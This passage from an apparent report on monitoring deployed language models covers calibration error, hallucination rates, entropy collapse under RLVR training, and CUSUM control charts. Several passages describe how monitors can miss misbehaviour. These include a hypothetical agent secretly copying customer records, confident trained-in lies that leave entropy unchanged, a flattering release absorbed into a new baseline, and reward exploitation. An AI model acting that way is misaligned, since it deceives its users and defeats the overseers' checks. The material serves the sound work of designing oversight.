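The ECE is 0.10. This model is overconfident in every group, but an underconfident model with gaps of the same size would get the same score. Like the PSI, the ECE can be above zero by chance alone. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers at 80 percent confidence, the share that are correct will typically differ from 80 percent by about 3 points.

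A highly accurate classifier can still be poorly calibrated. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) examines a neural network that sorted 10,000 images into vehicles and animals. The network's scores were far too close to 0 and 1. A score of 0.99 for "vehicle" corresponds to a probability of only about 0.66 on the paper's fitted correction curve. Such a curve can correct the scores, but they may become miscalibrated again if conditions shift.

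Saeed and colleagues measured calibration under shifts of this kind for language models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as where to route a support ticket. Further training and a fitted temperature reduced the calibration error on their shifted test sets from 0.289 to 0.087, which still left an average gap of almost 9 percentage points between confidence and accuracy.

### When nobody knows the right answer

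Franck and colleagues also chart calibration over time, which requires the model's prediction and the eventual outcome for each case. In lending, the outcome may take 12 months to arrive, and du Pisanie and colleagues explain that banks use population stability measures in the meantime. A chatbot's operator may never learn whether its medical or legal advice was right. Users who complain are a poor sample, since someone given a convincing wrong answer has little reason to complain.

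The simplest way to estimate accuracy without labels is to use the model's average confidence. This assumes that the model is still calibrated, which is what is in doubt. In the invented example above, average confidence is 84 percent and accuracy is 74 percent, so the estimate is 10 points too high. If accuracy fell further while confidence stayed the same, the estimate would still be 84 percent.

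Other substitutes look for drift in some quantity that usually accompanies errors. A KS test on confidence works only if the model's confidence changes when it starts to fail. Distance from a reference set of embeddings works only if the model makes more mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. Saeed and colleagues found that this second condition held for some shifts, such as a task with many more options. It failed for a set of unfamiliar but easy requests, and for knowledge questions that resembled the reference data but that the model answered confidently and wrongly. They therefore left embedding distance out of their error score.

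A test that compares the mix of the model's last 50 choices with the reference frequencies was more successful. It detected 95 to 99 percent of shifts in how often each option was correct, which the detectors based on confidence and embeddings missed. But the test assumes that the old mix is still the right one. If a ticket router suddenly sends twice as many customers to the billing department, the cause may be a faulty invoice run, and the router may be entirely right.

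Another check is to reorder the options and see whether the model still picks the same one. This doubles the computation in Saeed and colleagues' system, and a model can pass by picking the same wrong option each time.

### Guessing, calibration and alignment

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures a related habit, guessing when a model does not know the answer. Its factual test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, takes all the questions a model did not answer correctly and reports what the firm calls the hallucination rate, the share that the model answered wrongly rather than partially or not at all.

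This rate varies greatly among leading models. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put it at 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11 percent and its Gemini 4 Argon 4 percent, both at high effort. If two models each answered 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, the one with a rate of 59 percent would give 236 wrong answers and the one with a rate of 4 percent would give 16.

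A model that guesses may still know a lot. Astra had the second-highest accuracy on the same test, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Gemini 4 Carbon combined a low rate with the best overall score on the test in October, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) note in *AA-Omniscience* that most benchmarks reward guessing over admitting ignorance, which reinforces overconfidence during training.

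Even these figures can drift for reasons unrelated to the models. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Two months later, the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra was 59 percent, but this increase may not reflect a difference between the two Astra models, because in October the firm had removed questions that had become too easy.

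A high guessing rate is a fault in a reference tool, but it is weak evidence of misaligned behavior, because a model can guess wrongly without having any aim that conflicts with its users' wishes. Good calibration does not rule out misaligned behavior either. A coding agent that secretly copies customer records could still predict exactly how often its programs will pass their tests, which would give it an ECE of zero.

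When the misaligned behavior consists of false answers, calibration data may contain evidence of it. The probability a model gives to an answer reflects how likely it is to write that answer, so a model that has learned in training to lie reliably may give the lie a probability near 1. An evaluator with the correct answers would see overconfidence, but couldn't distinguish the lie from an honest mistake made with the same confidence. Rare lies also have little effect on the ECE, since 10 lies among 10,000 answers can change it by at most 0.001.

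Poor calibration can also be harmless. A translation tool that reports 60 percent confidence and is right 95 percent of the time has an ECE of 0.35, more than three times the ECE of the overconfident model in the table. Its users may waste time checking good translations, but a correction curve would fix most of the problem.

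## How does reinforcement learning change entropy and calibration?

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts and makes the successful ones more likely. Developers use a form of it called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to improve language models at mathematics, programming and other tasks where software can check the result. The software might compare a final answer with the known solution or run a program through tests. RLVR often improves accuracy greatly and often lowers output entropy, sometimes almost to zero. Average entropy can therefore shift when a company releases a model with more of this training, even if users send the same requests.

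### From rewards to probabilities

Many developers use a training method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization) or a variant of it. For each problem the model writes a group of responses, and the check gives each one a reward, such as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then calculates each response's advantage, which measures how well it did compared with the rest of its group:

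advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If six of eight responses are right, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. Training then makes the tokens in the right responses more likely and those in the wrong responses less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

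Suppose a model answers a problem with 12 in 70 percent of its attempts, 15 in 20 percent and 10 in 10 percent. If 12 is right, the model earns the most reward by always answering 12, which would reduce the entropy of its answers from 0.80 nats to zero. Part of the fall in entropy is therefore successful learning. If 10 is right, entropy rises at first as the model answers 10 more often, then falls as 10 becomes its main answer.

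The first case is more common because developers usually start with a model that already has some skill, so its more likely answers are more often right. Verma (2026) explains in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that a drop in entropy also leads to further drops. A model with lower entropy tries fewer alternatives, so it finds fewer new successes, and training then reinforces an even narrower set of responses. Researchers call a rapid fall of this kind entropy collapse.

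### The covariance account

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, worked out how a single training step changes entropy. Let p(a) be the probability of a possible next token a. If training changes the token scores slightly, then approximately

change in entropy = −Cov( ln p(a), change in the score of a )

The covariance is over tokens sampled from the model's own distribution, and it is positive when the scores of likelier tokens rise the most. Under the simplest training rule, a token's score changes by η p(a) A(a), where A(a) is the token's advantage and η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of each step.

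Take the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 again. If training raises the score of the likeliest token by 0.1, the covariance is 0.031 and entropy falls from 0.80 to 0.77 nats. If it raises the score of the rarest token by 0.1 instead, the covariance is −0.015 and entropy rises to 0.82. Penalties have the opposite effects. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, arrange the possibilities in four quadrants:

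| | Likely token | Rare token |
|---|---|---|
| In a right response | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| In a wrong response | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

All four happen at once during training, and their balance determines whether the average rises or falls. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tracked the sum of the estimated changes over all tokens while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, with GRPO (*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*). For the first 50 steps, the sum was strongly negative and entropy fell from about 0.25 to nearly zero. The sum then approached zero.

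The covariance formula explains the average change in entropy better than the change at individual tokens. When Cui and colleagues trained a similar model, the covariance stayed positive throughout and followed the rate at which entropy fell. But the derivation assumes each score can be adjusted separately, whereas changing a real network's parameters alters many scores together. Hao and colleagues also object that the estimate assumes the same entropy across different prompts in a batch. In their tests on three models, the estimate had almost no correlation (at most 0.05) with the actual change in entropy at each token. Their formula, which accounts for the token's surrounding entropy and for limits on the size of each update, reached a correlation of about 0.4.

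### Trading entropy for accuracy

Cui and colleagues also found that entropy and accuracy moved together so regularly that one curve could describe a whole training run:

R = −a exp(H) + b

R is accuracy on test problems, H is output entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and training set. The researchers fitted the curve to 11 models from four families, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and trained on mathematics or programming problems. If a were 0.2 and b were 0.7, accuracy would be 37 percent at an entropy of 0.5 nats, 48 percent at 0.1 and 50 percent at zero. Because entropy can't go below zero, the highest accuracy the curve allows is b − a, which is 50 percent in this example.

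Averaged over the 11 models, 73 percent of the fall in entropy and 76 percent of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of about 1 percentage point.

An operator cannot reliably use such a curve to infer a model's accuracy from its entropy, because the relation holds only when developers do nothing to control entropy, and Cui and colleagues do not consider it universal even then. Their remedy for entropy collapse limits updates on the small share of tokens with the highest covariance. With one version of it, a 32-billion-parameter model averaged 52.2 percent on seven sets of mathematics problems, compared with 45.8 percent under ordinary GRPO. Its entropy was also much higher, by more than tenfold once the ordinary run had leveled off.

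Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, broke the link between entropy and accuracy in another way. They added a term to the training objective that pushed entropy back up whenever it fell below its level before training, about 0.37. Accuracy on a set of competition problems kept rising and ended above that of a model whose entropy had collapsed. Across test sets, the correlation between entropy and accuracy ranged from −0.89 for programming to 0.63 for following instructions, so entropy can't serve as a general measure of model quality in this setting.

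### A search agent that stopped exploring

Verma recorded entropy collapse in a Qwen3 agent with 4 billion parameters that answered questions by querying a search index. In the first version of the training, entropy fell 63 percent over 250 steps, from 0.188 to 0.070. Verma logged only the endpoints and interpolated the curve between them, so we can't tell how abrupt the fall was.

As entropy fell, the responses in each group became more alike and earned similar rewards, so the advantages shrank and learning stalled. More training would only have made the responses less varied. The run did not crash, and the reward could still look acceptable.

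Verma then added an entropy bonus to the training objective to keep the model uncertain. A small bonus failed to stop the collapse, and a large one raised entropy so much that the output became incoherent. No fixed setting worked for a whole run, because the downward pressure on entropy changed during training. A later version used one of Cui and colleagues' covariance methods. Its entropy swung up and down, then settled at around 0.73 and drifted down toward 0.64 by step 750. Versions of the same agent therefore ended with a ninefold difference in entropy because of choices about the training method that were unrelated to whether the agent behaves as intended.

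### Why GRPO, DAPO and GSPO differ

Much of the difference between training methods comes from clipping, a rule that limits how far one round of updates can move the model. The software tracks the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. In GRPO, this ratio is typically limited to between 0.8 and 1.2. Once training has pushed a token's ratio to either limit, the software ignores further pushes in the same direction.

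The limits affect likely and rare tokens differently. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the upper limit at 0.012, but a token with a probability of 0.9 can never reach it, because that would require a probability of 1.08. The upper limit therefore mainly restricts increases in the probability of rare tokens in successful responses, and those increases raise entropy. Hao and colleagues counted the clipped tokens in the first ten steps of a GRPO run and confirmed that most had low probabilities.

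DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raises the upper limit on the token ratio to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8, which lets the probability of rare tokens rise further. GSPO limits the geometric mean of the token ratios over the whole response, and its upper limit is also looser than its lower one. For a response of 1,000 tokens, the suggested settings let the probability of the whole response change by a factor of between 0.74 and 1.49. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods on Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. GRPO cut entropy by nearly 90 percent, while DAPO and GSPO kept considerably more of it.

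DAPO does not always hold entropy steady. In some of Petrenko and colleagues' runs, entropy rose uncontrollably. In another, whether it rose or fell depended on how the computer rounded numbers. Training software commonly stores values in a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. The ratio is the exponential of a difference between two rounded logarithms, so rounding errors that average zero in the difference make the ratio too high on average. For example, errors of +0.1 and −0.1 multiply the ratio by 1.105 and 0.905, which average 1.005. Tokens then reach the upper limit too early and the lower limit too late, which pushes entropy down. Petrenko and colleagues corrected the rounding and switched to a 16-bit format with more digits. With DAPO on an 8-billion-parameter model that operated simulated apps, entropy collapsed before the change and rose rapidly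 after it.

The number of updates per batch also matters. To save computation, developers often update the model several times on the same batch of responses. Jin and colleagues found that entropy ended at 0.118 with one update per batch and 0.018 with four. But Xu and colleagues saw nearly the same collapse with one update as with eight. They used a learning rate almost three times higher for the single update, which may explain why making fewer updates didn't prevent the collapse.

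In Jin and colleagues' runs, entropy after training was a poor indicator of accuracy. All the trained models in the table started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the accuracies are averages over five sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | Entropy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.37 | 20.4% |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 0.118 | 44.1% |
| GRPO, four updates per batch | 0.018 | 45.0% |
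| GRPO with the upper limit raised to 1.28 | 0.539 | 44.0% |
| GRPO with entropy pushed back toward its starting level | 0.309 | 45.4% |
| Learning only from tokens with advantages of zero or more | 0.015 | 42.3% |
| Learning only from tokens with advantages of zero or less | 0.884 | 42.7% |

The last two models have almost the same accuracy, but one has 60 times the entropy of the other. An operator who knew only that RLVR had doubled a model's accuracy couldn't tell whether its entropy should have risen or fallen.

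### Confidence after training

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 had already described a loss of calibration during post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. GPT-4's post-training relied on human feedback. RLVR uses automatic checks instead, but it also seems to make a model's confidence less useful.

Jin and colleagues compared the average log-probability per token that the model gave to its right and wrong answers. Before training, right answers generally had higher probabilities. GRPO raised the probabilities of both and narrowed the gap between them. To test whether entropy was involved, the researchers added a term to the objective that rewarded or penalized entropy. Penalizing entropy, with a coefficient of −0.001, made both effects worse than under ordinary GRPO. Rewarding it reduced both effects, more so with a coefficient of 0.002 than with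 0.001. The more severe a model's entropy collapse, the more overconfident the model was.

This is good evidence that the two problems are related, but Jin and colleagues use "miscalibration" for two different things. The narrowing gap is a loss of discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The rise in confidence is a loss of calibration only if confidence rose more than accuracy, which more than doubled during the same training. For example, a model whose confidence rose from 30 to 50 percent while its accuracy rose from 20 to 45 percent would be better calibrated than before.

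A loss of discrimination is still a problem for monitoring. If right and wrong answers have similar log-probabilities, perplexity can't separate them well, and a threshold chosen for the old model will flag a different share of responses. The entropy classifiers that Memoli Buffa and Del Corro trained would probably become less accurate too. A classifier that learned to treat low entropy as a sign of correctness would give high scores to nearly every response from a model whose entropy had collapsed, including the wrong ones. The operator would have to check new answers and retrain the classifier.

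### Entropy as the reward

Developers can also lower entropy deliberately. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) replaced the correctness check with a reward of −H, where H is the average entropy of the response. Training this way, without correct answers or human ratings, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 11.0 to 27.0 percent on problems from the AIME, a hard mathematics contest for high school students, and from 76.2 to 82.3 percent on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

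Part of the gain came from learning the expected answer format, since rewarding format alone raised the AIME score to 15.6 percent. For most of the tests, including these two, the researchers also trained on the questions they later used to measure accuracy, though without the answers. Even so, a monitor set to detect a sudden drop in entropy would have raised an alarm over an improvement.

The reward does not depend on whether an answer is correct, so the method works only because confident answers were already more likely to be right. A wrong response with an average entropy of 0.05 nats gets a reward of −0.05, while a right one with an entropy of 0.30 gets −0.30, so training would favor the wrong one. Accuracy rises as long as such cases are uncommon, but each one teaches the model to be confident in an error, which an entropy monitor would then miss.

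This is a general problem with training on a statistic also meant to serve as a warning. Before such training, low entropy is a by-product of what the model has learned, so it carries some information about correctness. Afterward, it partly reflects that the model was trained to produce low entropy. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o had a similar weakness, because OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings both to train and to test the model.

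Holding a statistic steady during training can make it less informative, much as pushing it down can. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes training an open reasoning model, Skywork-OR1, with software that automatically adjusts the weight of an entropy bonus to keep entropy from falling below a target. Because this adjustment can mask changes that would otherwise lower entropy, the weight of the bonus may be more informative than entropy itself. Outside customers can't see that weight, which is one of several reasons why training records can reveal things that a model's outputs do not, such as the model exploiting flaws in its reward.

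### A new reference period for each release

All these results come from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, mostly trained on mathematics, and the researchers generally measured entropy on training problems. The changes probably extend beyond those problems. Hao and colleagues observed that entropy on the training set was a good guide to entropy on unseen questions. Jin and colleagues trained a model only on mathematics, but it also became less uncertain about the text of prompts from other fields, though by a smaller amount. An update could therefore change entropy much more for some tasks in a company's traffic than for others.

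Suppose a harmless release lowers average entropy by 0.118 nats, the drop in Verma's first run. If entropy varies between responses with a standard deviation of 0.3 nats, and the operator averages 10,000 independent responses a week, the change is about 39 standard errors. If instead one response in 100 becomes misaligned, and each misaligned response's entropy shifts by 0.5 nats, the average moves by only 0.005 nats. That is less than two standard errors, and less than a twentieth of the change from the harmless release.

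If the operator kept the old reference period, the monitor would signal a change every week after such a release, since entropy wouldn't return to its former level. The practical solution is to collect new reference data from the new version and measure later changes against it. The same applies to token frequencies, response lengths and refusal rates if the release changes them. Resetting the calibration baseline takes longer because it requires a new set of checked answers.

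Resetting the reference prevents the monitor from detecting any failure that arrived with the release, because it now treats the released model's behavior as normal. If the new version flatters its users from the first day, the new reference period consists of flattering responses. The next week's responses look the same, so every drift divergence stays near the level expected from chance. The monitor can still detect a later change, such as a faulty system prompt or a new pattern of misuse.

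A reference period should last at least a week, because traffic usually differs between weekdays and weekends. The GPT-4o update began rolling out on a Thursday, and OpenAI had recognized the problem by Sunday. A monitor still collecting its new reference period would have had no basis for an alarm during those days.

Developers can reduce the gap by running the old and new versions side by side on similar traffic before the full release. This removes seasonal changes and shifts in the task mix from the comparison. But it measures only the total effect of the release, and developers don't know how large the intended part should be. If entropy falls by 0.12 nats, better mathematics might account for all of it, or for only 0.10, with the other 0.02 coming from a new habit of agreeing with users. Cui and colleagues' curve could predict the accuracy that should accompany a given fall in entropy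 in one particular training run, but a model can match that prediction and still flatter people.

Repeatedly resetting the reference period can also hide slow change. If each of ten releases raises the refusal rate by one percentage point, every comparison with the previous version shows only a small change, while the rate climbs from 10 to 20 percent. An operator can guard against this by comparing each release with the oldest reference period as well as the newest, which would show that the rate had doubled.

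## How does a control chart decide that a statistic has moved?

A control chart plots a statistic over time and raises an alarm when the statistic, or a running total based on it, crosses a preset limit. Factories have used such charts since the 1920s to notice when a machine drifts out of adjustment. The limits depend on the mean and standard deviation of the statistic during the reference period. They must be wide enough that ordinary noise rarely crosses them but narrow enough that a real change soon does.

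### The Shewhart chart

The oldest design, named after the physicist Walter Shewhart, considers each reading by itself. If μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation in the reference period, the chart raises an alarm when a reading falls outside

μ − 3σ to μ + 3σ

Suppose an operator records average output entropy every hour. In the reference period, the hourly averages had a mean of 0.50 nats and a standard deviation of 0.01, so limits three standard deviations from the mean are 0.47 and 0.53.

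The average run length (ARL) is the expected number of readings until an alarm. The in-control ARL measures the time between false alarms when nothing has changed. The out-of-control ARL measures the delay in detecting a change. If each reading independently has the same probability p of crossing a limit, then ARL = 1/p. For readings that follow a bell curve, p is 0.0027 when nothing has changed, so the in-control ARL is about 370.

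If the true mean rises by one standard deviation, to 0.51, the upper limit is only two standard deviations away. Each reading then has a probability of about 0.023 of crossing it, so the out-of-control ARL is 44.

The chart is slow because it checks each reading against the limit separately. Ten hourly averages of 0.52 in a row would almost never occur by chance, but none of them crosses the limit.

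### The cumulative sum chart

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. Each reading x is first converted into standard deviations from the mean, y = (x − μ)/σ. The chart then keeps two running sums, one for increases and one for decreases:

C⁺ₜ = max(0, C⁺ₜ₋₁ + yₜ − k)

C⁻ₜ = max(0, C⁻ₜ₋₁ − yₜ − k)

Both sums start at zero, and the chart raises an alarm when either exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k makes the sums tend to fall when nothing has changed. The max keeps them from going below zero during a long quiet spell, since they would then take longer to reach h after a real change. Common settings are k = 0.5 and h = 5. The table applies them to six hourly averages from the same example.

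| Hour | Entropy, in nats | y | C⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.510 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.520 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.515 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.520 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 0.520 | 2.0 | 5.5 |

The CUSUM raises an alarm in the sixth hour, while a Shewhart chart of the same readings does not. The sum was last zero just before hour 1, which gives a rough estimate of when the change began, and an engineer can check whether anybody altered the system around then. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, gives a formula for the new mean, μ + σk + σC⁺/N, where N is the number of readings since the sum left zero. Here the result is 0.514 nats.

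*A Note on Efficient Performance Evaluation of the Cumulative Sum Chart* (Polunchenko, 2016) describes a more general version of the chart, which explains the choice of k. Let f₀ be the probability density of a reading x before the change and f₁ the density after it. The general chart adds ln(f₁(x)/f₀(x)) at each step, which is positive when the reading is more likely under the new distribution and negative when it is more likely under the old one. For a bell curve whose mean rises by d standard deviations, this logarithm is d(y − d/2). The best allowance is therefore half the shift the operator wants to catch, so k = 0.5 suits a shift of one standard deviation.

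### Run lengths in hours

The next table gives the ARLs of both charts in hours, for hourly readings. The figures come from *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, except the row for a shift of 0.25, which comes from JMP, a maker of statistical software.

| Shift in the mean, in standard deviations | Shewhart chart, 3σ limits | CUSUM, k = 0.5 and h = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 370 hours (15 days) | 465 hours (19 days) |
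| 0.25 | 281 hours (12 days) | 139 hours (6 days) |
| 0.5 | 155 hours (6 days) | 38 hours |
| 1 | 44 hours | 10 hours |
| 2 | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| 3 | 2.0 hours | 2.6 hours |

A CUSUM chart gives fewer false alarms than a Shewhart chart and detects a shift of one standard deviation four times as fast. OpenAI took about two days to recognize the problem with its GPT-4o update. If the update had moved some hourly average by one standard deviation, a CUSUM chart would typically have raised an alarm in time to help, while a Shewhart chart would have taken about as long as the staff did. Either alarm would have shown only that the model had changed.

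For large jumps the Shewhart chart is slightly faster, so operators often run the two together. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues (2024) similarly found that three-sigma limits worked well for spotting individual medical images of the wrong kind, while a CUSUM worked well for catching small, persistent drift. In a simulated clinic with 100 chest X-rays a day, their method detected within two days that the share of wrong images had risen from at most 1 percent to between 3 and 5 percent.

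An operator can also make a CUSUM more sensitive just after a repair, when the fault may remain. Starting both sums at h/2 instead of zero cuts the average delay in detecting a one-sigma shift from 10.4 readings to 6.4, and lowers the in-control ARL only from 465 to 430. This setting would suit the hours after a change like the one OpenAI made to GPT-4o's system prompt that Sunday night.

These are averages, and individual run lengths vary widely. When nothing has changed, a Shewhart chart raises its first false alarm within 39 hours one time in ten, and within 257 hours half the time. An alarm two days after monitoring starts is therefore weak evidence that the limits are wrong.

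### The Lorden bound

Lowering h speeds up detection but brings more false alarms. In 1971 the mathematician Gary Lorden established how good this trade-off can be. Let γ be the required in-control ARL, and let P₀ and P₁ be the distributions of the statistic before and after the change. For large γ, the worst-case average delay of any chart is at least about

ln γ / KL(P₁‖P₀)

Itkin (2026) explains the formula in terms of evidence in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*. Each reading after the change adds KL(P₁‖P₀) nats of evidence on average. To keep false alarms as rare as required, a chart must accumulate about ln γ nats before raising an alarm. Lorden also showed that the CUSUM approaches this limit as γ grows, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a survey of his work. That result assumes the operator knows both distributions.

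When the mean of a normal distribution shifts by d standard deviations, the KL divergence is d²/2, so a one-sigma shift gives half a nat per reading. With γ = 465, the delay formula gives 6.14/0.5, or about 12 readings, while the CUSUM in the table takes 10.4. A chart can detect a shift sooner than the formula predicts because the formula leaves out terms that matter at ordinary run lengths. The formula is therefore a better guide to how delay grows than to the exact minimum delay.

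When the signal is strong, false alarms can be made much rarer with little added delay. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) notes that the CUSUM's in-control ARL grows exponentially with its threshold, while the detection delay grows only linearly. Raising the in-control ARL tenfold, from 19 days to more than six months, adds about 5 hours (ln 10/0.5) to the delay for a one-sigma shift.

Small shifts are much harder to detect, because halving the shift quarters the divergence and so quadruples the bound. If a failure affects a tenth as many responses, it moves the average a tenth as far, and the bound becomes a hundred times longer. In the table, the Shewhart chart gives an alarm every 281 hours after a quarter-sigma shift and every 370 hours with no shift, so an alarm is only weak evidence that the statistic has moved.

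The divergence in the formula measures how much the statistic's distribution changes, and a large change in behavior may change that distribution only slightly. If a model begins to lie and its lies have the same distribution of entropy as its honest answers, the divergence is zero, and no threshold or amount of traffic will let an entropy chart detect the lying.

Itkin measured a loss of this kind in detectors meant to notice when a model starts to hallucinate, that is, to make statements its source material does not support. The detectors were tested on 2,700 human-labeled responses, using 33 measurements per token. These included token probabilities and the output of a model that checks for contradictions, so they were richer than output statistics alone. With one false alarm allowed per 100 tokens, the bound on the delay was 1.3 tokens. The best detectors caught fewer than a third of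 the hallucinations, and took 11 to 13 tokens to catch those. Counting the misses, the average delay was 56 to 66 tokens. The learned score preserved less than a quarter of the divergence in the measurements, and recalibrating it could not recover the rest.

### Independence, baseline and variance

The run lengths above assume independent readings, a known reference mean and standard deviation, and constant variance. Logs from a deployed model usually violate all three assumptions.

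Dependence between readings affects a CUSUM most, because a CUSUM adds up successive readings. If the correlation between one hour and the next is 0.5, and halves with each further hour, the standard deviation of a day's average is about 1.7 times what it would be with independent hours. A daily cycle is worse. If entropy runs one standard deviation above its mean from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. because of the type of work people do then, the upper sum gains about 0.5 an hour and reaches the threshold of 5 by early evening every day. The operator can avoid this by comparing each hour with the same hour in earlier weeks.

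Xie suggests looking for a change in the distribution of a reading given what came before it, so that ordinary dependence becomes part of the baseline. This is difficult with text. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a chart that follows a model's reasoning token by token and has a mathematical limit on false alarms. But the limit holds only if the expected signal stays below a set level at every token, whatever came before. The researchers could not establish this for real reasoning because the signal depends on its own history.

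A factory example shows how much the stated ARL can depend on such assumptions. *A Digital Pheromone-Based Approach for In-Control/Out-of-Control Classification* (2025) charts temperatures on a production line 30 times an hour, which should give one false alarm per 12.3 hours of production on average. Two readings in a row fell outside the same limit on a February day when production halted twice, but also on a January day. If the noise were independent, both readings in any given pair would fall outside the limits about seven times in a million. Either the process had changed on both days or the assumptions were wrong, and the chart can't show which.

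The second assumption fails because the operator must estimate the baseline from a limited reference period. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* considers a standard factory procedure that uses 25 small groups of measurements. The estimated standard deviation is less than 90 percent of the true value one time in ten. An estimate of exactly 90 percent puts the three-sigma limits at 2.7 true standard deviations, and the in-control ARL drops from 370 to 144. The chapter recommends widening the limits until the in-control ARL has a 90 percent chance of reaching its target. In an example with 100 reference readings, this widened the limits of a related chart by 15 percent.

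Baselines also transfer poorly between tasks. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applied the same CUSUM to solutions from two sets of mathematics problems. It needed a threshold of 11.4 on one set and 47.7 on the other to give false alarms on about 5 percent of healthy solutions. *KAISEN* (2026) tested CUSUMs on models that predict patients' risk of disease and found that the same thresholds missed changes in one group of patients and gave false alarms in another. It recommends no default. An operator should choose a target in-control ARL in advance and set the threshold using normal data from the population the system serves.

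An hourly average is noisier when it covers fewer responses. Suppose an operator sets three-sigma limits using daytime readings, and a quarter as many requests arrive at night. The standard deviation of the hourly average doubles at night, so the limits are only 1.5 nighttime standard deviations from the mean, and the chart gives a false alarm about once every 7.5 night hours. The operator can fix this by calculating the standard deviation separately for each hour from the number of responses in that hour.

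A control chart can also detect a change in variance. If a new version becomes more certain on some requests and less certain on others, the average may stay the same while the hourly readings vary more. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* describes a second CUSUM, based on the size of each deviation regardless of its direction, that detects a 50 percent increase in the standard deviation after about 19 readings. Running it alongside the ordinary chart helps show whether the mean or the spread has changed.

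### Fixed and moving references

Even a well-estimated baseline goes out of date. A fixed reference always uses readings 1 to T₀, while a moving reference uses the last w readings before the current one, so the limits follow the statistic. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) compared the two on a simulated group of five AI agents that asked one another questions and remembered the answers. The correct answers to 40 questions stayed the same, but the answers to another 10 changed from time to time, so the agents had to keep learning to remain accurate.

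The chart followed a single number that summarized the agents' answers to all the questions. With a fixed reference taken from steps 100 to 300, the number drifted below the lower limit and triggered repeated alarms, although the agents were only learning as intended. With a moving reference of 200 steps, it stayed mostly within the limits. But moving limits adjust to any change that is gradual enough, whether it is harmless or harmful. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off.

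With a moving reference, alarms set off by a sudden change will stop once the window contains only readings from after the change, even if nobody has fixed the cause. A second chart with a fixed reference would still show the difference.

Some drift-detection software compares each reading with the average of all readings so far, including the current one. Franck and colleagues consider it more reasonable to leave out the current reading, which would otherwise pull the average toward itself.

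### A chart for confidence

The calibration CUSUM, which Franck and colleagues developed, tests whether a model's stated probabilities still match what happens. The operator first decides what kind of miscalibration to look for. Suppose the concern is overconfidence severe enough that an answer given with 90 percent confidence is right only 75 percent of the time. Each checked answer with that confidence then adds one of two numbers to the sum:

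if right: ln(0.75/0.90) = −0.18

if wrong: ln(0.25/0.10) = +0.92

If the model really is right 90 percent of the time, the average step is −0.07 and the sum stays near zero. If it is right 75 percent of the time, the average step is +0.09 and the sum climbs. The same rule, which in this case halves the logarithm of the odds, gives steps of different sizes for answers with other levels of confidence.

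The mix of confidence levels varies over time, so a fixed limit would not give a constant rate of false alarms. Franck and colleagues simulate thousands of sets of outcomes at each step, assuming the stated probabilities are correct, and set the limit so that only a chosen small fraction of the simulated sums exceed it. When they aimed for one false alarm per 200 steps, the measured in-control ARLs were between 205 and 234 steps. With one outcome per step, the chart detected four kinds of miscalibration after 28 to 43 outcomes on average. But in each test, the chart was set up to detect the kind of miscalibration that was present.

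They then tried the chart on the network that sorts images into vehicles and animals, this time trained without any birds or airplanes. The chart raised no alarm for 3,500 images. Birds and airplanes then began to make up half of the images, and the chart raised an alarm at the 33rd one. Two other versions, set to detect different kinds of miscalibration, missed the change. An operator who does not know how calibration will fail therefore needs several charts.

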